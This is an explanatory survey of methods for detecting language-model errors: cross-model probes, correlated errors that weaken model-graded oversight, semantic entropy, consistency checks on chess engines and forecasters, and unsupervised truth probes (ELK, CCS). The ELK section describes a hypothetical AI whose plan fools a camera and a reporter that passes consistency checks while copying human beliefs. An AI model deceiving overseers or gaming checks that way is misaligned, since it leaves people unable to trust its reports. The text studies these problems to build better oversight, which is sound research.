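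$$(1-\lambda)\, s_M + \lambda\, s_V$$

where $s_M$ is the score from the first model's probe, $s_V$ is the score from the second model's, and $\lambda$ is a weight chosen on validation data. The second model only has to process the answer once, which is much cheaper than sampling many answers from it.

The improvement could come from the second model encoding more knowledge or just different knowledge. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent science errors, the model's own probe scored 0.825 when trained on the same kind of question. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with Qwen's probe, so most of that gain may come from the larger model's greater knowledge. A probe on the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored only 0.813 alone, but combining it with Qwen's probe gave 0.845, which is better evidence that the two models' activations contain different information.

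### When a second model helps

A second model can expose a repeated error only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions the same way every time and is right on 80. A second model agrees with 72 of the right answers. If it also agrees with 2 of the 20 wrong answers, 97% of the answers they agree on are correct. If it agrees with 12 of the wrong ones, only 86% are correct, which is little better than the first model's 80% accuracy.

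Tan and colleagues chose their approach because they found little overlap between models' self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They studied five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that, when a model's repeated answers agreed, other models disagreed with it more if the answer was wrong. Adding a measure of this disagreement to the usual self-consistency score improved error detection on ten long-form tasks.

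However, different models often choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' published answers to multiple-choice questions, using 71 models from one leaderboard and 349 from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

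These rates are compatible with the 9.6% because the two studies measured overlap differently. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and the models had a short list of wrong answers to choose from. Tan and colleagues counted every question that the first model got consistently wrong, including those that the second got right, and the models wrote their own answers. Tan and colleagues' measure is closer to the overlap that matters for detection, but their result comes from a single pair of models.

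Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when the models come from different companies and have different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Shared errors are a problem for the common practice of using one model to grade another, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. In Kim and colleagues' data, graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

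Models agree on some wrong answers because almost any model is likely to choose them. Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to separate out this effect in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and compared how often each pair gave the same wrong answer with the rate expected from the other 36 models' errors on the same questions. On their scale, 0 means the pair shared no more wrong answers than expected, and 1 means it shared as many as possible. The average was 0.167 for pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for pairs with the least similar, so even the least similar pairs shared more wrong answers than expected on average.

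They measured similarity by how much one model's text helped compress the other's, after removing the effect of character frequencies. Sorting the pairs by how far their answers differed in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139). A second model whose answers seem very different is therefore not necessarily a more independent check.

Ding checked whether models from different providers made the same errors on 46 of the GPQA science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, about twice the rate expected from each model's preferences among the options. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance. The samples are small, and faulty answer keys could also make correct answers look like shared errors.

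### What correlated errors cost

If the errors of $N$ numerical estimates have an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent estimates would:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of unknown quantities. On the main data set, the errors of different models correlated at 0.59, which makes 30 estimates worth 1.65 independent ones. Estimates from the same model correlated at 0.91, so by the same formula 30 of them are worth 1.1. Using different models was therefore only slightly better than asking one model repeatedly.

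*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77 on average, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of this correlation would remain even if the models reasoned independently, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But the paper says the errors of human forecasters, who face the same surprises, typically have a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3.

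Models that judge which of two replies is better share errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of frontier judges from different providers correlated at 0.42 on one benchmark, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. In a panel of three judges from the GPT, Claude and Grok families, errors correlated at 0.56, so the panel provides about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

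Shared errors can also make a vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Someone without an answer key would not know which model was the best.

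Unanimity across different model families can still be strong evidence that an answer is correct. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of four models from different families agreed on an answer that was marked wrong on only 6 of 198 GPQA problems and on none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of those six answers were correct, but the grading program failed to recognise them. On the other four problems, the models made the same mistake for the same reason, such as leaving the same details out of a chemical's name. The models seem to have written out their answers instead of choosing from a list, which makes accidental agreement on a wrong answer less likely.

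### Tests on newer models

Semantic entropy does much worse in recent tests than in the 2024 paper. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models on seven benchmarks, usually with ten samples per question at temperature 1. On answers from GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62. The share of false answers with an entropy of 0, meaning that all the samples fell into one group, ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts.

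The grouping method probably explains part of this decline. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped answers with similar enough numbers, rather than testing for entailment. This can put two different dates or amounts in the same group. On amounts read from handwritten cheques, semantic entropy scored exactly 0.50. A variant that used the degree of similarity instead of groups scored 0.77 on the cheques and 0.75 on the financial summaries, so GPT-5.4's answers did vary in ways that the grouping had hidden. But on factual questions about finance and law, the same variant scored only 0.54, which suggests that the answers to those questions contained little useful disagreement.

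Token probabilities caught some of the errors that semantic entropy missed. For GPT-5.4, Pawar and colleagues measured how much the average log-probability of an answer's tokens varied between samples, and this measure scored between 0.56 and 0.81. But when all samples fell into one group, their token-based measure scored 21% to 56% of false answers, depending on the benchmark, as more certain than the median correct answer. Classifiers that combined both signals did best or tied for best in 11 of 26 comparisons, but they need labelled examples from the same kind of task. Each benchmark had at most 200 questions, and the leading methods were usually too close to rank.

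Disagreement between repeated answers is an especially poor sign of error when a model is most confident. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers to which two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B, assigned an average probability of at least 0.95. Agreement between ten samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the models' next-token probabilities did better, at 0.69 and 0.73.

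Token probabilities may not be a reliable replacement, though, at least for models that reason before answering. Althoubi found that when Qwen3-8B gave its answer a high log-probability, the answer was more likely to be correct with reasoning switched off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning switched on. A detector calibrated in one mode could therefore flag correct answers as false in the other.

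## Logical checks on chess engines and forecasters

A model can give the same answer to a question in every sample and still contradict itself on a related question. Consistency checks test for these contradictions using rules that the correct answers must satisfy, whatever those answers are. Fluri and colleagues proposed them for systems whose answers nobody can grade, either because the system is better than any human at the task or because the truth is not yet known.

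### Chess engines

No human can reliably correct a top chess engine's rating of a position, but a beginner can often see that two positions are equivalent. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman open-source engine that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win).

The checks on the chess engine used four rules. A forced move should not change a player's prospects, because the player had no alternative. Playing the engine's recommended move should not change them either, because the engine's rating of a position already assumes that both sides play their best. If the board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting it should make no difference. Swapping White's and Black's positions should also make no difference.

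The tests of three of the rules used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. The tests of rotations and reflections required positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they used 200,000 randomly generated positions with eight pieces each. The table gives the share of positions where two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Change to the position | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
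|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing a forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White and Black | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Rotations and reflections have the highest rates partly because Fluri and colleagues tried seven versions of each board and recorded the largest difference.

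Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

Leela rates a position by searching through possible continuations, and more search made it more consistent. With eight times as much search, the number of failures on recommended moves fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the contradiction.

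Fluri and colleagues found more large contradictions by searching with a genetic algorithm than by testing random positions. The algorithm keeps the positions with the largest contradictions, exchanges pieces between them, makes random changes and repeats. On rotated boards, it found differences above 0.75 in 0.08% to 0.2% of positions over three runs, compared with 0.01% for random search, but it found fewer small differences. A low failure rate on random positions is therefore a poor guide to how many large failures a deliberate search would find.

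They also tested two versions of another engine, Stockfish, after adjusting both to play about as well as Leela. The version that rates positions with a neural network changed its rating by more than 0.25 after 5.1% of its recommended moves. The version with hand-written rules did so after only 1.6%, which shows that two systems of equal strength can differ a lot in consistency. However, the hand-written version had to search about 50 times as many positions to play equally well. With the same amount of search as the neural version, it played worse and was about as inconsistent or more so, so the extra search probably explains its greater consistency.

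### Forecasts and legal judgments

Fluri and colleagues ran similar tests on forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, and rewording a question should not change the forecast. Some quantities can move in only one direction, so a model should not predict a slower 100-metre world record for 2036 than for 2032. Probabilities should also obey Bayes' rule, $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$.

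| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

When the researchers repeated identical questions instead of rewording them, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations, so randomness was not the main cause.

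The researchers then tried to improve consistency by telling the models to write out the opposite question first and answer both together. GPT-4's strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposites but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on rewordings. Violations of Bayes' rule did not change significantly. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a small piece of evidence, but later work confirmed the problem it raised, which is that a model trained or prompted to pass a limited list of checks is not necessarily consistent in general.

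The legal tests also found contradictions. Fluri and colleagues took the criminal records of 1,560 suspects, made ten better or worse versions of each, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

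### Measuring a contradiction as a guaranteed profit

Fluri and colleagues used a separate formula for each check, which made the scores hard to compare or combine. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) replaced these formulas with a single measure, the arbitrage metric. It treats a forecaster's probabilities as market prices and measures how much a trader could earn from them without risk.

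In this imaginary market, a trader can move the price of a question from $q$ to $p$. The trader earns $\ln p - \ln q$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't. Either amount can be negative. The violation is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee across a group of related questions. If the probabilities are consistent, the violation is 0.

For an event and its opposite, the metric has an exact formula. If the forecaster gives probability $a$ to the event and $b$ to its opposite, the violation is

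$$V(a,b) = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

Take a forecaster that gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite:

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.4} + \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.6}\right) = -2\ln(0.4472 + 0.5477) \approx 0.01$$

Paleka and colleagues set their failure threshold at 0.01, which corresponds to giving the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election. The metric is stricter near certainty. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.89 and its negation 0.01, the total is also off by 0.1, but the violation is about 0.057. The first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the second a 1% chance, which is a much larger disagreement in odds than in the election example.

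The metric has no term for what actually happened. Accuracy needs a separate measure, usually the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability of event $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Perfect forecasts score 0, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

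Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 to an event and 0.1 to its opposite, and the event does not happen. The probabilities sum to 1, so the violation is 0, but the Brier score is 0.81 on both questions. The inconsistent forecaster above, who gave 0.5 and 0.6, would have scored 0.25 and 0.16 on the same event. One miss doesn't prove that 90% was an unreasonable forecast, but a forecaster could miss like this on every question and still pass every negation check.

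### Which checks go with accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They collected 242 resolved questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions were about events after the models' training data ended.

GPT-4o then wrote logically related questions, such as negations and combinations of two events. To avoid absurd pairings, the researchers had a language model rate how relevant the questions in each combination were to one another, and kept the 200 highest-rated of 2,000 for each check. Another model call rejected groups that lacked the intended logical relation. Each forecaster answered every question separately, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another.

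They compared 15 forecasters built from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, and left out any that did worse than always answering 50%. The table lists the ten checks and the correlation between each check's average violation and the Brier score. A high positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Rule | Prediction sites | News |
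|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
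| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions. The negation check predicted it fairly well on questions from prediction sites, but on news questions the forecasters that violated it more were, if anything, more accurate. With so few forecasters, some of these differences between checks could be due to chance. A second metric, which measures violations in standard deviations, gave higher overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

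One possible reason the conditional checks succeed is that a forecaster can't pass them with vague answers. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, but it fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. Its violation of 0.07 is seven times the threshold.

General ability probably explains much of the overall correlation, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues report that the models' error rates on college-level exam questions unrelated to forecasting correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the arbitrage metric's 0.62 and 0.49.

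Even capable models often failed the checks. On questions from prediction sites, o1-mini exceeded the threshold on 58% of negation pairs and 41% of conditional groups. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 groups of questions about events up to 2028, so researchers can compare long-range forecasters without waiting for the outcomes. This use of the correlation is reasonable, provided nobody has optimised the forecasters for the checks.

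### Correcting a forecaster with its own contradictions

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, which takes a question, generates related ones and gets a forecast for each from GPT-4o-mini. It then computes the consistent probabilities that would earn the imaginary trader the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the one for the original question. For a question and its paraphrase, the result is the average of the two forecasts on a log-odds scale.

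The corrected forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other, because each question has its own related questions. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. Combining 0.5 and 0.6 corrects the first forecast to about 0.55, while combining 0.6 and 0.7 corrects the second to about 0.65. Repeating the correction on its own output can shrink the gap, but the cost grows quickly. Using all ten checks for four rounds would have cost about $2,500 per question even with this cheap model, so the researchers tried only a few combinations.

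The table gives average violations and Brier scores on the news questions after four rounds. Lower is better in every column.

| Checks used for the correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Conditional | All ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
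| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction reduced violations of the checks it used. Correcting for negation cut negation violations by almost 90%, but it doubled violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. The paraphrase and expected-evidence corrections improved accuracy slightly, and the expected-evidence correction also reduced violations of most other checks. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or make forecasts more consistent on checks it was not optimised for.

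The metric's arithmetic helps explain why. The trader's guaranteed profit is also a guaranteed improvement in the forecasts' total logarithmic score (the log of the probability given to what happened), but individual forecasts can still get worse. In the earlier example, the correction changes 0.5 and 0.6 to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the score of the forecast for the event falls by 0.106 and the score of the forecast for its opposite rises by 0.117. If it doesn't happen, the first score rises by 0.096 and the second falls by 0.086. The total always improves by about 0.01, but ArbitrageForecaster returns only the first forecast, whose score can fall by about ten times that amount. Whether that forecast improves on average depends on which of the two original forecasts was better informed, which the contradiction doesn't reveal.

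A consistency score can track quality across forecasters and still fail as a target. Consistency and accuracy rise together across models largely because both depend on how much a model knows and how well it reasons. Adjusting the probabilities after a model has produced them changes the score without adding any knowledge. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on the metric could exploit it in the same way, and suggest having an adversary generate new checks that the model is likely to fail.

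Their table offers some support for keeping some checks in reserve. Ranking its five model versions by average violation across all ten checks gives almost the same order as ranking them by Brier score. On the negation check alone, the least accurate version scores best. Five versions of one small model are weak evidence, but they suggest that untargeted checks can remain somewhat useful after the targeted ones have stopped tracking accuracy.

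### Newer forecasters and training

A forecaster can pass many separate checks and still be incoherent when someone considers all its forecasts together. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes testing them all at once with a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The test looks for a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to make money from the forecaster. If the forecaster gives probability $p_i$ to each event $E_i$, the largest guaranteed profit is

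$$L(p) = \max_b \min_\omega \sum_i b_i\left(\mathbb{1}_{E_i}(\omega) - p_i\right), \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1$$

where $b_i$ is the stake on event $i$ (negative for a bet against it), $\omega$ ranges over the possible outcomes, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. With probabilities of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite, the bettor stakes half a unit against each. The bettor receives 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55 and pays out 0.5 whichever event occurs, for a certain profit of 0.05.

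By de Finetti's theorem, this profit is 0 exactly when some probability distribution fits all the forecasts. Andrews recommends the measure for both testing and training, but stresses that this distribution could still describe the world very badly. Training would therefore need other signals too.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied this test to language models' forecasts of events constructed from stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had richer logical relationships. Adding irrelevant details to the context could increase the incoherence tenfold.

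Training for accuracy can improve consistency as a side effect. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 questions generated from news reports, with rewards based on what happened. The model became much more consistent on the long-range checks from Paleka and colleagues.

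*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of removing contradictions from the same forecasts. It tested GPT-5.1, equipped with a web search tool, on 1,587 questions from a forecasting benchmark. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, including its opposite, sets of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and chains in which each event implies the next. GPT-5.1 forecast each of these separately and gave its reasons.

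They then fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the forecasts and reasons in a group and revise the probabilities. The training objective gave about equal weight to the Brier score on real outcomes, a penalty for inconsistency, and a penalty for moving far from the original forecasts. The table compares this method with simpler ones and with versions of it that leave out one part. The second column combines violations on opposites and on sets of alternatives.

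| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Full method without the inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% |
| Full method without GPT-5.1's reasons | −2.7% | −82% |
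| GPT-5.1 given the forecasts and reasons, without fine-tuning | −5.8% | −18% |

Making forecasts perfectly consistent improved accuracy only slightly in one case and reduced it in another. Using the smallest possible change to make them consistent treats all the forecasts in a group as equally good, but they were not. GPT-5.1's original forecasts had a Brier score of 0.152, while its forecasts for the opposite outcomes had a worse score of 0.176, even though each pair concerned the same event. Moving the two towards each other averages out some noise but also pulls the better forecast towards the worse one.

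Yuan and colleagues say their method overcomes the apparent trade-off between consistency and accuracy. It improved both, but the inconsistency penalty does not seem to have contributed to the gain in accuracy. Without the penalty, accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the full method's, but violations were much larger. Removing GPT-5.1's reasons instead preserved most of the consistency but eliminated most of the accuracy gain. Unlike the probabilities alone, the reasons contain evidence about which of two conflicting forecasts to believe.

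## Searching a model's activations for a consistent notion of truth

A model can give a false answer even when its activations contain the information needed for a true one. A model that imitates human writing may repeat a popular misconception, and one trained on human ratings may learn to write whatever raters accept. Some researchers have therefore applied consistency rules to a model's activations instead of its answers.

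### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. For each plan it could carry out, the AI predicts what a camera will show, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. To predict that video correctly, the AI must somehow take the tampering into account, even though the video doesn't show it.

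Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that reads its internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and in those situations two different reporters would do equally well. One translates the model's representation of events into human terms, while the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and in those cases nobody can supply the right answer for training.

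One proposed remedy is to penalise reporters that contradict themselves across situations. Suppose two scenarios are nearly identical, but a person could spot the tampering in only one. A reporter that copies human beliefs would report tampering only in that one, and this inconsistency might reveal the copying. Christiano and colleagues object that a reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply without reporting the truth. They call this argument far from conclusive, because some check might make honest answers easier to compute than consistent false ones.

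### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a practical method for yes-or-no questions. They hoped that truth is one of the few features in a model that always flip when a statement is negated. If so, researchers could find it without labels, perhaps even for questions no human can answer.

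They first turned each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They ran both texts through the model and recorded its activations at the last token. The most obvious difference between the two texts is the final word, so they subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts.

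They then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

Here $\tilde\phi(x)$ stands for the normalised activations and $\sigma$ is the conversion function. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ but does not change the language model. The weights define one direction in the space of activations, and the output depends only on how far the text's activations lie along that direction.

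For a pair $x^+$ ("Yes") and $x^-$ ("No"), the loss that training tries to minimise is

$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalises outputs that don't sum to 1, and the second penalises a lack of confidence. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04. Neither term is enough alone, because outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 make the first term zero, and outputs of 0 and 0 make the second zero. To answer the question, the method averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85.

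The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", because swapping the two outputs leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation was more accurate on the test questions, so the method could never score below 50%. They also describe a way to identify the "true" end without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them should be false, so joining them with "and" should produce a false statement. The side where the probe puts the joined statement should therefore be the "false" side.

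### The original results

The tests used six models and ten sets of questions, which covered sentiment, topics, entailment, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. The averages leave out T0 because it was trained on nine of the ten sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The second column is for the model's own answers, adjusted so that each option came up half the time, and the last is for a probe trained with correct labels.

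| Model | Own answers | CCS | Top principal component | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

CCS was 4 points more accurate on average than the models' own answers, though almost two thirds of that gain came from T5 alone. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt.

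The probe did more than copy the models' outputs. When the set-up was designed to make DeBERTa's outputs uninformative, the probe classified product reviews with 93.7% accuracy, against 71.6% for the outputs. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by opening the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This doesn't establish that the model encoded correct answers while giving wrong ones. An opening with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual text may have caused the drop, and it barely affected most of the other models.

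The fourth column of the table is a problem for the theory behind CCS, because the method it reports uses no consistency rule in training, yet scored within about a point of CCS on average. The method takes the difference between the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the top principal component. Its score suggests that CCS's performance comes mostly from the contrast pairs.

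### Why the loss does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is not special in the way Burns and colleagues had hoped. (Farquhar also led the later *Nature* paper on semantic entropy.) Take any yes-or-no feature of a question $q$, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let $h(q)$ be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if not. Now suppose a probe outputs $h(q)$ for the "Yes" text and $1 - h(q)$ for the "No" text. Its loss is

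$$\left[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\right]^2 + \min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0$$

The first term is 0 because the two outputs sum to 1, and the second is 0 because one of the outputs is 0. The probe's total loss is therefore 0, even though it answers "yes" to every question with an even number of letters.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes, using a corrected loss that treats outputs near 1 as confident, as well as outputs near 0. Any probe can be changed to give any desired set of answers by replacing each output $p$ with $1 - p$ on the questions where its answer differs from the desired one. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, so the probability of "yes" falls from 0.85 to 0.15. Under the corrected loss, both pairs have a penalty of 0.01 for inconsistency and 0.01 for lack of confidence, so the loss does not favor either answer.

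These theorems show that the loss cannot distinguish truth from other features, but they don't show that training will find the wrong feature, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A linear probe can detect only features that a weighted sum of activations reveals, and the number of letters in a question may well not be one of them. Experiments are needed to determine which of the available features the probe finds.

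### What the probe found instead

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, using 50 random starting points in each test. In the first test, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, the probes' accuracy at judging whether reviews were positive fell to about 50%, chance level. Many of them instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

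The second test used a more realistic distraction, with each prompt saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes then mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, although the instruction-trained T5 showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word at the end of the prompt matched the word attributed to Alice, rather than finding a representation of her beliefs.

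In a third test, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who answers wrongly whenever a text is about a company, without stating her answer to the question. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would, while classifying other topics well. Probes based on principal components remained accurate, as did all the methods on the instruction-trained T5.

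Supervised probes worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the correct answers, but the unsupervised methods had picked out something else. Researchers can detect this when they have labels, but CCS is meant for questions without them.

### Why prominent features win

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why CCS and principal components so often find the same thing. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of a pair's two halves along some direction. Normalisation makes the average of each 0, so the variance of their difference is

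$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

The first two terms are large when the positions are far from 0, which makes the probe's outputs confident. The last term adds to the variance when the two halves lie on opposite sides of 0, which makes the outputs consistent. The differences therefore tend to vary a lot along a direction with a low CCS loss. This means that CCS favours salient features, those most prominent in the model's representation of the data.

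"Banana" may not cancel out even though it appears in both halves of a pair, because models can also represent combinations of features, such as a particular ending together with a particular label, and these combinations change between the halves. Suppose that along some direction the "positive" half exceeds the "negative" half by 3 in "Banana" prompts and by 1 in "Shed" prompts. Normalising the whole data set subtracts the average difference of 2, leaving +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". A probe can use this direction to give confident, opposite outputs that depend only on the added word.

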